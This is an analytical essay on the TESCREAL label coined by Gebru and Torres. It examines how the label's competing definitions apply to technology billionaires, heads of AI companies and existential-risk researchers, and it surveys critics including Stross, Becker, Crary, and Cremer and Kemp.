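# Whom TESCREAL claims describe: technology billionaires, heads of AI companies and existential-risk researchers

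## What does TESCREAL mean, and what is it meant to explain?

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023. They hold that the seven form one "bundle", and that it explains why so many well-funded companies have set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Critics have since applied the label to investors, philosophers, heads of AI companies and researchers who study the dangers of AI, although many of these people publicly oppose one another.

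AGI has no agreed definition, and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to Gebru and Torres's work, begins with this point. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Hendrix (2025) notes in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term. A superintelligence would be a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold, and some researchers consider a badly aligned superintelligence the greatest such risk. Others expect the same technology to cure diseases and end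 scarcity. Gebru and Torres offer one explanation for both expectations.

### The seven ideologies

All the dates here are approximate, because the word, the community and the best-known text often appeared years apart.

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities, perhaps so far that their descendants would count as "posthuman". The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and the modern movement took shape in the late 1980s. Extropianism, the first organised version of that movement, was libertarian and looked forward to limitless growth in intelligence, order and lifespan. Globaia traces it to 1988 and the philosopher Max More's Extropy Institute. Singularitarianism adds the expectation of a "Singularity", when self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to comprehend. The word dates from 1991, and a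 bestseller by the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread the idea in 2005. Cosmism has Russian roots in the late 19th century, but Gebru and Torres mean the version in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who imagines humans merging with machines, uploading their minds, settling the stars and eventually engineering space and time.

Rationalism here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason better, and many worry about AI. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. It first focused on global poverty, and its central organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, dates from 2011. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, grew out of effective altruism. Torres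 dates the word "longtermism" to 2017 but also counts people who worked on existential risk before then as longtermists.

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and treats the next three ideologies as variations on it. The rest fit that description less well. In a 2023 public conversation with Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said the "REAL" part of the acronym need not be transhumanist. She saw the common thread as a habit of maximising some measure of value. Torres agreed that utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximise total well-being, had been hugely influential across the bundle, but added that one can be an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

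### From a draft to a label

Gebru and Torres proposed "TESCREAL" to avoid repeating a long list of ideologies, Torres wrote in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Gebru had approached Torres, who had spent years in the longtermist community before turning against it, about a paper on how eugenic thought influences the pursuit of AGI. As the two wrote, they found that they could hardly name an influential person without listing several affiliations. Their standard example is the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, calls himself a transhumanist, expects a singularity, helped to found longtermism, and directed an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, credits both authors with the coinage.

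The term TESCREAL spread before the paper about it was published. Gebru presented the work at a 2023 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* cited the talk that same year. Newspapers took up the term, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". The paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Critics of the term include Brennan, who asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative at all.

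### The argument of the 2024 paper

Gebru and Torres start from an engineering problem. Developers can test a system with a specific application against the standards for that application. A tool that transcribes medical dictation, for instance, has a known input, a correct output and countable errors. Nobody can draw up equivalent tests for a system that is supposed to do anything, so Gebru and Torres argue in their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that nobody can properly test "AGI" for safety. They then ask why so many people in the field treat building it as a goal that needs no defence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that they looked for an answer in texts by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on the money and ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics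 and transhumanism.

Their case begins with people and communities, and Bostrom is one of many people who link the ideologies. Yudkowsky was active among the Extropians in the 1990s, founded an institute devoted to the Singularity and then started LessWrong. Goertzel, who wrote the Cosmist manifesto, also took part in Extropian circles and helped write the first book on AGI, in 2007. Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, where towns have grown into one another until no clear border remains. On this view, the seven ideologies are stages of one movement, each shaped by people who had already shaped another.

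Gebru and Torres trace that movement back to two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted to improve "human stock" over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second wave came with genetic engineering and related technologies, which made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves because first-wave eugenicists developed it, among them Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Philosophers call the newer form "liberal eugenics" because it leaves the choice to individuals, whereas the old programmes relied on the state. Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

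Gebru and Torres also make a more contentious claim, that the prejudices of the first wave survived along with its ideas. Torres cites a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Torres considers the apology inadequate. The paper also points to Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks, which includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will outbreed more intelligent ones. And it draws on Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on members of the community and that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

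Gebru and Torres find a shared vision of the future across the bundle, in which people or their digital successors escape ageing, vastly increase their intelligence and spread through the universe. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that 10^58 digital people could one day exist, and compares it with the 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional poverty today. If every life counts equally no matter when it is lived, the future outweighs the present, though longtermist philosophers make this case more formally. Gebru and Torres liken the vision to a religious account of the end of the world, with paradise for those who get the technology right and an apocalypse for those who get it wrong.

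AGI is the means to that paradise, which is how the history is meant to explain the race to build it. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, argues that a superintelligent system could take over the work of building utopia, and that utopia is probably out of reach without one. On this reasoning, humanity must build AGI as fast as it can while making sure that the builders can control it. Someone who accepts these premises and grows afraid of AGI may respond by trying to build a safer system before someone careless builds a dangerous one. Gebru sees that pattern in the founding of one AI company after another. As Jaiswal reports it, she and Torres claim that the ideologies drive the race even though some of the people who pursue AGI do not hold them.

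Gebru and Torres worry most about how the race to build AGI affects people alive now. They argue that it produces systems with no defined scope, which nobody can test adequately, and that training these systems uses energy and data on a scale that harms marginalised groups most. They say that talk of human-like machines helps companies avoid responsibility for how they treat workers and users, and that the language of "AI safety" lets a firm present itself as humanity's guardian while it sells unsafe products. They conclude by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and to give up on a "presumably all-knowing system such as AGI".

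### Three groups of people

People have applied this argument to different groups. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the institute's page about the paper, opens with big technology companies "throwing money" at AGI and chief executives who promise that utopia will arrive soon. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, applies the same argument to the AI safety movement, whose members spend much of their time warning about what those chief executives are building. Whether the argument can fit both depends on who is meant, so it helps to distinguish technology billionaires, heads of AI companies and existential-risk researchers.

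Billionaire investors and donors make up one of them. Jaiswal lists those named in the paper: Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. According to the paper, these current and former billionaires have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

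The heads of AI companies run firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, which train the most capable general models. They decide what to build and when to release it.

Existential-risk and safety researchers study severe dangers from AI or try to reduce them, working at universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies. Of these researchers, Torres most often names Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. The group also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural-network methods behind current AI. Both now warn of extinction, but Gebru said at the Truthdig event that neither had originally belonged to the bundle. In her account, deep-learning researchers and people from the TESCREAL movement came together through companies like DeepMind and OpenAI.

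Some people belong to two groups. Musk is an investor who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. Altman runs OpenAI and has invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to prolong human life. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

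### Belief, shared premise and cause

To call someone a TESCREAList may be to make any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A critic who applies the TESCREAL label to someone may mean that the person holds the beliefs. In Truthdig, Torres defines a TESCREAList as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle". The same article also offers a looser test, a link to more than one of the ideologies, and the two tests do not always cover the same people. Claims about belief should be judged by what a person has said, written and done.

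Or the critic may mean that the person shares a premise with people who hold the beliefs. Torres puts Yudkowsky and Andreessen in one camp for this reason. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone if developers build it under anything like present conditions, while Andreessen thinks that very unlikely and calls developing AI a moral obligation. But according to Torres, both men look forward to much the same technological future and differ mainly over the odds of reaching it. Sharing other premises implies much less agreement. Someone can believe that advanced AI might cause human extinction without wanting to live forever or colonise space, and an effective altruist can give to the global poor without any opinion about digital minds. A critic making this kind of claim has to say which premise the two people share and how many of the other beliefs follow from it.

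The last possibility is a causal claim that the ideas produced the AGI race. Torres makes this claim in the reference entry, writing that the race "emerged out of" the movement. It could be true even if most engineers at the AI companies had never heard of Cosmism. It could also be true of a philosopher who opposes the race, if a warning about superintelligence persuaded some entrepreneur that it was worth building. And a person might hold all seven sets of beliefs without having influenced any company. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but says that the profit motive is "only part of the picture". Testing the causal claim therefore requires finding out who founded and funded the companies, what reasons the founders gave, and whether the same firms would have pursued AGI for the revenue alone.

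## Who counts as a TESCREAList?

Torres has defined "TESCREAList" in several ways since 2023, and the definitions cover different sets of people. Which definition is used matters because the word is an accusation as well as a description. In a later reply to sceptics, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym? Read this*, Torres grants that people who hear the word as a term of abuse are not entirely wrong, since it was meant for people whom Gebru and Torres see as racist, sexist and dangerous.

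### Where the definitions draw the line

The stricter of the two tests in Torres's June 2023 article for Truthdig requires a person to endorse "most or all" of the bundle. Read literally, that means at least four of the seven ideologies, but they overlap, which makes them hard to count. Torres treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and Cosmism as variations on transhumanism, and Brennan calls Cosmism a near-synonym of Extropianism. Someone who wants to enhance the human body, expects superhuman AI soon and hopes that many kinds of posthuman will settle space can therefore meet the test with no involvement in effective altruism, while a philosopher who belongs to the Rationalist community, practises effective altruism and defends longtermism has only three of the ideologies and does not meet it.

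Later in the same article, Torres proposes to count as a TESCREAList "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", and gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples. Torres does not define "linked", and the evidence they give ranges from founding LessWrong to retweeting a paper by Bostrom. They also describe Google's co-founder Larry Page as an adherent of "digital utopianism", which they call a version of TESCREALism, although no letter of the acronym stands for it.

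The link test also does not require a person to still agree with the ideas. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres also mentions in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) having worked as a research assistant on one of Kurzweil's books. Read literally, the test would make Torres a TESCREAList too, which they obviously do not intend.

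Any two people who each endorse four of the seven ideologies must share at least one, because four plus four is more than seven. Under the link test, two people with links to two ideologies each may share none, as when one is an Extropian who awaits the Singularity and the other is an effective altruist who reads LessWrong. So the link test cannot by itself support a statement about what all TESCREALists want.

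In the reply to sceptics, Torres adds the condition that a TESCREAList must hold a "posthuman eschatology" (an eschatology is a doctrine about how history ends). Torres means the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, either by transforming ourselves or by building AI systems that replace us. Someone who only predicts posthumans does not qualify. Torres calls the condition necessary, but then uses the word for "those who want to create posthumanity", as if the condition were also sufficient. Torres also warns that Gebru may interpret the term differently, which seems likely given her remark that the Rationalist, effective-altruist and longtermist part of the acronym need not be transhumanist.

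Torres writes that all TESCREALists hope for much the same thing, a paradise in space that superintelligent AI will make possible for posthumans. Under the posthuman test, which counts only people who want posthumans as TESCREALists, much of that statement is true by definition, so it can't be treated as a discovery about Silicon Valley.

In the TESCREAL FAQ, which appeared at about the same time as Brennan's 2024 essay, Torres denies ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. Torres excludes effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare and have no interest in AGI or longtermism. This exemption fits the posthuman test fairly well, but it does not cover effective altruists who have no wish for posthumans and care a great deal about AGI because it might kill people now alive, even though they also fall outside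 the test. Many safety researchers could be in this position.

In the *First Monday* paper, Gebru and Torres make a claim about ideas more than about members. They write in the abstract that a "normative framework" motivates much of the pursuit of AGI, and that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread within "the movement to build AGI". Globaia, whose guide takes its list of affiliations from the paper, adds that not everyone with ties to these ideologies believes all their views, and that many people who work on AI do not realise how close they are to them. This vagueness about who belongs does little harm to an argument about what drives the race to build AGI, but it is a more serious problem when a critic calls a named person a TESCREAList.

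By November 2026 Torres was using TESCREAL to name something much larger, "the dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley". The reply to sceptics contains a similar claim, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. On this account, many of them never say so for the same reason few people announce that the Earth is round.

Torres illustrates the point with an imagined party. Some guests want to upload their minds, some want humanity to hand over to its artificial successors, and one wants to pause AI research until somebody has solved alignment. All of them hope that posthumans of some kind will spread through the universe. The guests stand for real people, but Torres chose them, so the party cannot show how common such views are. A LessWrong commenter on the piece guessed that 5–10% of adults in Silicon Valley, and fewer than 20% of technology companies' employees,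 are transhumanists in Torres's sense. A survey that asked about beliefs instead of labels could measure this, but neither Torres nor the commenter cites one.

### Six cases

The tests give conflicting results when applied to particular people. The verdicts below assume that Torres's evidence is accurate and that "most" means at least four of the seven ideologies.

Yudkowsky is the easiest person to count as a TESCREAList. He contributed to the Extropian, singularitarian and Rationalist movements, and Torres reports that he wants a well-aligned superintelligence to turn people into digital posthumans. Andreessen once called himself a TESCREAList, and has written that AI could "profoundly augment human intelligence" and make interstellar travel possible. Those hopes fit the transhumanist side of TESCREAL, but they are not evidence that he accepts effective altruism or Rationalism. Augmenting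 people is also not obviously the same as creating a new species.

Musk founded Neuralink, which aims to merge brains with AI and "jump-start the next stage of human evolution", and he called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Altman has invested in longevity research and signed up with Nectome, a company that preserves brains for future uploading, but has questioned the "branding" of longtermism. MacAskill co-founded effective altruism and defends longtermism, and Torres also calls him an advocate of transhumanism.

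The last case is a researcher who studies how AI systems fail and has no tie to any of the seven movements. The final column shows only whether someone would fall under Torres's generalisation about Silicon Valley.

| | Endorses most or all | Has links to more than one | Wants to create posthumans | Falls under "nearly everyone in Silicon Valley" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
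| Musk | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Altman | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacAskill | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Safety researcher with no ties | No | No | Not on account of her work | Only if she works there |

Only Yudkowsky clearly passes every test, and he wants to shut down the AI race that the label is meant to explain. MacAskill, whom Torres gives as an example of a TESCREAList, probably fails the stricter test in the same article. The three businessmen all qualify through links, but on the other tests their membership depends on how one reads a few public remarks and investments. The safety researcher qualifies only if one infers her beliefs from her workplace, which is weak evidence of anyone's cosmology.

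Torres's recent usage comes closest to the link test. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres complains that journalists give a platform to "people in the TESCREAL movement", and names the safety figures Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon and Nate Soares along with Bostrom. A week later, Torres discussed a *New York Times* profile of Anthropic's chief executive under the heading "Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList". By Torres's account, the profile describes Amodei's involvement in effective altruism and Rationalism, Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's influence on his thinking, and his long-standing worry that the Singularity could go wrong.

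Those facts easily satisfy the link test, but they do not show that Amodei wants to create posthumans, which Torres considers necessary for counting as a TESCREAList. Torres points elsewhere to an essay in which Amodei expects superintelligence to make mind uploading possible within years. That is better evidence, but Amodei could expect this without wanting it.

### What people believe and what their debates assume

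Brennan concedes that the term can help outsiders who know nothing about transhumanism to understand the writing of Yudkowsky and Andreessen. The two men disagree about almost everything to do with AI policy, but according to Brennan their disagreement rests on shared assumptions. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the technologies that will matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

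Brennan argues that people in Silicon Valley share an outlook but often fail to notice it because they mostly talk to one another. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree about very little. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, to be free to criticise them and to live under the same laws. Explaining this to the peasant would require a term such as "liberal democracy".

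Brennan complains that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of the conversations they join. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and still reject transhumanism and Extropianism. In Brennan's view, Torres writes as though anyone who believes one of these ideas believes all the others. Brennan adds in a footnote that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

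The peasant in the political comparison would be right that both parties accept elections, but could not infer from this that a Republican supports the Democrats' tax plans. Similarly, a researcher can publish in a field whose founders hoped to colonise space, use their vocabulary and answer their arguments, while hoping only that the next AI system does not get anyone killed.

Still, this is a larger concession than Brennan suggests. The view that our descendants *should* spread across the stars is a substantive claim about what is good, and anyone who holds it has accepted much of the future Torres describes. Brennan and Torres hold fairly similar views of Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but they differ over everyone else under discussion.

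Brennan's charge also overstates what Torres explicitly says. The FAQ rejects the view Brennan attributes to them, and even the 2023 article allows that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views in the community. The charge fits Torres's inferences better. In the reply to sceptics, Torres reasons that a transhumanist in Silicon Valley probably also believes in the Singularity, that someone who believes in the Singularity probably accepts a cosmist or longtermist future, and that someone who accepts such a future probably thinks we should bring it about through superintelligence.

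Each step may be reasonable and the conclusion still unreliable. If, for illustration, each of the three steps holds for 80% of the people still included at that point, then all three hold for only about half of transhumanists (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). That may be enough to generalise about a group, but it is little better than a coin toss for judging what a particular person believes.

Torres sometimes links effective altruism to transhumanism more directly, writing that effective altruism "in the context of Silicon Valley means 'longtermism'", and that longtermism is just libertarian transhumanism plus expansion into space, on utilitarian foundations. By these definitions, anyone in Silicon Valley with ties to effective altruism believes in transhumanism, and the FAQ's distinction for effective altruists applies only outside Silicon Valley.

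### Do the seven parts belong together?

Other critics doubt that there is a single bundle to belong to. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, said on the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy* in December 2024 that "I've never in my life met a cosmist", and joked that he was apparently great friends with them. This is a fair point against the idea of seven living communities whose members all know one another, but not against Torres's argument that Cosmist hopes survive under other names. Torres regards Cosmism as nearly identical to longtermism, apart from longtermism's more explicit ethical theory, and keeps Extropianism in the acronym for its influence while admitting that the movement is mostly defunct. If a letter can stand for an influence instead of a group, the number of letters that apply to someone is a poor test of whether they are a TESCREAList.

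Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes made a more political objection in their June 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the criticisms of these philosophies, and certainly of the Silicon Valley elites. But they argue that the label imitates a conspiracy theory, because it ties together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets and ignores each one's progressive wing.

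The claim about exclusivity cannot be right if taken strictly, since Bostrom and others have combined several of the ideologies without obvious contradiction. The point about politics is stronger. The socialist novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society, the Culture, in which benevolent AIs govern and people routinely modify their own genes. A socialist who wanted to build something like it might pass the posthuman test, but would reject the libertarian part of what Torres describes as the core of the bundle, a *libertarian* version of transhumanism. If the politics are essential, the posthuman test admits too many people. If they are not, the bundle reveals less about Silicon Valley's politics than its critics suggest.

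In a Religion News Service article of May 2026, the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address the criticism about history.

The reply to sceptics, which names Lazar as a "TESCREAL denier", contains a fuller response. Torres challenges him to explain how the race to superintelligence began without mentioning all seven ideologies, and says that it cannot be done. Even if Torres is right, Lazar's objection can stand, because the ideologies could all be necessary to an explanation without being sufficient. A full explanation may also need academic computer science, military funding, cheap computing power and the hope of profit.

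### Which definition can support which claim?

A critic who says that someone believes in the TESCREAL future needs evidence that the person endorses most of the ideologies or wants to create posthumans. The link test is not enough, and the critic needs separate evidence for each person. The posthuman test is more useful than the test of endorsing most of the ideologies, because it requires looking for only one belief in what someone has written or said. But it leaves out many people critics would like to label TESCREALists, including some effective altruists and any safety researcher whose only aim is to keep living people alive.

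A writer can say that people share a premise without calling them TESCREALists. "Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that our descendants should settle the stars" is clearer and easier to check than "both are TESCREALists".

Links between people are most useful in the causal argument, which does not depend on whether those people agreed with one another. But links cannot show that anyone acted because of an idea, since people also meet, invest and take jobs for commercial reasons.

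The claim that TESCREAL is Silicon Valley's dominant worldview is about a population. Even if good survey evidence supported it, we couldn't infer from that what any one engineer thinks.

Most of the unfairness that critics of the term complain about comes from changing the test for the label partway through an argument. A writer labels someone a TESCREAList because of a grant, a friendship or a shelf of books by Kurzweil, and then blames that person for wanting to replace the human species. The grant may be real and worth reporting, but it doesn't show that the person wants this.

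## Which critics blame billionaires, and which blame researchers?

Critics who use the TESCREAL argument, or a similar one, often target different people. Some write about very rich men and mention philosophers only in passing. Others criticize the philosophers' reasoning and treat the money as secondary. In autumn 2026, several writers criticized both groups at once. One way to find out whom an argument concerns is to leave out one group and see how much of the argument still holds.

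### Critics of the rich

The science-fiction novelist Charles Stross criticises billionaires in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* (Scientific American, 2023). He names Musk, who wants to colonise Mars, and Jeff Bezos, who prefers giant habitats in orbit. He also cites Thiel's funding of research into AI and life extension, Mark Zuckerberg's $10 billion spending on a "Metaverse" taken from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, and Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto". Stross argues that these men grew up on a genre full of elitism, eugenics and far-right politics and are now spending their fortunes on making it real. He calls their ideology TESCREAL, a term he takes from Gebru and Torres. He writes that its promise of a destiny in space gives billionaires "an appealing justification for self-enrichment".

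Effective altruism and longtermism get one sentence, in which Stross says that both neglect present suffering to fund a better future centuries away. This is wrong about effective altruists who give to the global poor, but he could delete the sentence and lose nothing, and he accuses no existential-risk researcher of anything. (In a later interview with Black Belt News Network he described TESCREAL as what former Christians with an interest in technology produce when they "reinvent religion", which could fit a philosopher as easily as a billionaire.)

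Stross's essay is weakest in its account of influence. Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that Stross has no credible example of a billionaire who mistook a cautionary tale for a road map. Smith added that Stross spends most of the essay arguing instead that science fiction gave rich technologists bad values. Their reading habits alone can't establish that. Stross himself points out that Musk takes the names of his landing barges from Banks's novels about a socialist utopia, yet Musk evidently hasn't adopted their politics.

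The astrophysicist and science journalist Adam Becker makes a fuller case in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Becker agreed that the book aims to stop technology billionaires from setting the terms of debate about the future. He thinks they have found a near-religious faith that lets them see a "happy alignment" between what enriches them and what is good for everyone else. His examples include Altman, who proposed building a superintelligence and asking it for three things that would solve climate change, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who argued that since the world will miss its climate goals anyway, it should use even more energy to reach AGI quickly. Becker answers that the main obstacle to dealing with climate change is political persuasion, which a superintelligence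 could get around only by taking over the world.

Becker also calculates where endless growth would lead. Energy use that rises by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. By his estimate, at that rate humanity would be using all the energy on Earth within a couple of hundred years, and the whole output of the Sun a thousand years after that.

Becker's May 2025 article in The Guardian, *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, has a narrower target. Andreessen had said that changes in the Democratic Party pushed him and other billionaires towards Donald Trump. Becker replied that the politics of technology had not suddenly shifted and that "it was a homecoming". Their dispute is about billionaires' politics and need not involve philosophers.

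Becker's book, *More Everything Forever*, criticizes researchers as well as billionaires. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* lists Altman, Musk, Bezos, Andreessen and Moskovitz among the book's targets, but the political scientist Henry Farrell notes in his review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), that it opens with Yudkowsky. Del Río Rodríguez's hostile summary, *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, describes a whole chapter on effective altruism. In that chapter Becker interviews Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who founded the movement with MacAskill. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, but expects the danger to fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. In reply, Becker cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who points out that for humanity to last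 a billion years, the average risk of extinction would have to be no higher than one in a billion each year. Thorstad doubts that anyone could know so far in advance that the risk will be that low.

Thorstad's objection does not depend on whether any billionaire has read Ord. Becker's diagnosis of self-interest fits people who stand to profit from AGI, but it is much less convincing when applied to philosophers. According to Del Río Rodríguez, MacAskill and Ord give away up to 50% and 30% of their incomes, which Becker does not mention. Farrell, who admires Becker's book, makes a similar distinction. He writes that a founder's next funding round may depend on failing to understand the criticism, but "ordinary engineers and thinkers and writers face fewer such temptations". If Becker left out the researchers, he could still show that the billionaires' beliefs suit their interests, but he would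 find it harder to explain where those beliefs came from.

### Critics of the scholarship

The philosopher Alice Crary mainly criticises the researchers. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she names MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom and Nick Beckstead, another longtermist philosopher, and takes most of her evidence from their published work. MacAskill advised the charitable fund of Bankman-Fried's company FTX, which had committed large sums to organisations linked to him. Crary calls criticism based on such facts correct but "desperately incomplete", and Bankman-Fried's suspected fraud "a sideshow".

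Crary objects mainly to the longtermists' method. In her reconstruction, they assume that one can measure wellbeing from no particular standpoint, and so compare outcomes for people anywhere and at any time. They add that every extra person with a good enough life makes the world better, and that humanity is now unusually close to destroying itself. Together these claims can make a tiny reduction in extinction risk worth more than relieving a great deal of present suffering. Crary rejects the first assumption. She argues that recognising an injustice requires knowing the history and institutions that produced it, which a detached calculation leaves out. She therefore also rejects the alternative offered by Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who inspired effective altruism. Singer would shift the emphasis from extinction back to present suffering but keep the same method.

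Some effective altruists reply that they could in principle evaluate social movements or use qualitative evidence. Crary thinks their method rules this out, a claim that is harder to prove than the claim that they have rarely done it. This disagreement about method doesn't depend on anyone's wealth.

Crary's explanation of why longtermism succeeded depends on its rich donors. She says the view attracts them because it exempts the economy that made them rich from criticism, though she grants that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere. Her objection to counting future people does not apply to a safety researcher who fears for people alive today.

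Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021) as insiders. Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Two years before the word TESCREAL appeared, they described a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. They found it in the most widely read texts on existential risk, especially those by Bostrom and Ord, and treated it as an ideal type that individual texts and thinkers match to different degrees.

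Cremer and Kemp's sharpest criticism is of Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. They expect few people to agree. They propose studying what could kill everyone separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

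Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field treats dangerous technology as inevitable. Ord considers AI the largest contributor to existential risk in the next hundred years, yet he recommends research into aligned AGI rather than a halt or delay. Researchers who study biological risks are more willing to consider stopping dangerous work. Cremer and Kemp suspect this is because the techno-utopian future the field wants depends on AI but not on pathogen experiments. Their criticism was of texts published by 2021, and it would not be fair to Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down the AI race.

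These criticisms would apply even without the donors, but the worry about money would not. Cremer and Kemp list Musk, Buterin, Tallinn and Moskovitz among the field's backers and note that rich donors often hold advisory positions. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about writing the paper, Cremer reports that senior scholars privately told her and Kemp that they could lose funding for criticising central figures, and that some tried to prevent publication. She did not know whether the scholars' fears were justified, but she calls it "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst" when a few donors and their advisers steer a field.

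MacAskill replied to the post by offering to help fund critical work. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", the foundation started by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Those are decent answers, but scholars who depend on a handful of funders may censor themselves even if no funder retaliates. A less friendly reader of the paper objected that it left out the best case for its opponents' policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

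### The case for joining the groups

The best reason to criticise billionaires and researchers together is that they share funders, institutions and vocabulary. Musk gave money to Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute, and sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked. In *Book Review*, Karpf praises Becker for documenting how the thinkers' work "supports, and receives support from, the tech billionaire class". Farrell argues that one community of Rationalists, longtermists and people who expect the Singularity has captured most debate about AI, using ideas it developed long before the models existed.

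Members of the two groups sometimes sign the same statements. In 2023 Altman, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord all signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Some of the billionaires' ideas came from the philosophers, and the billionaires pay for the work, so a critic who looked at only one group would miss this connection. But signing the same statement does not show that people share a philosophy. Singer signed it too, and he has little patience with longtermists' emphasis on extinction.

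### From a billionaire's statement to a researcher's motive

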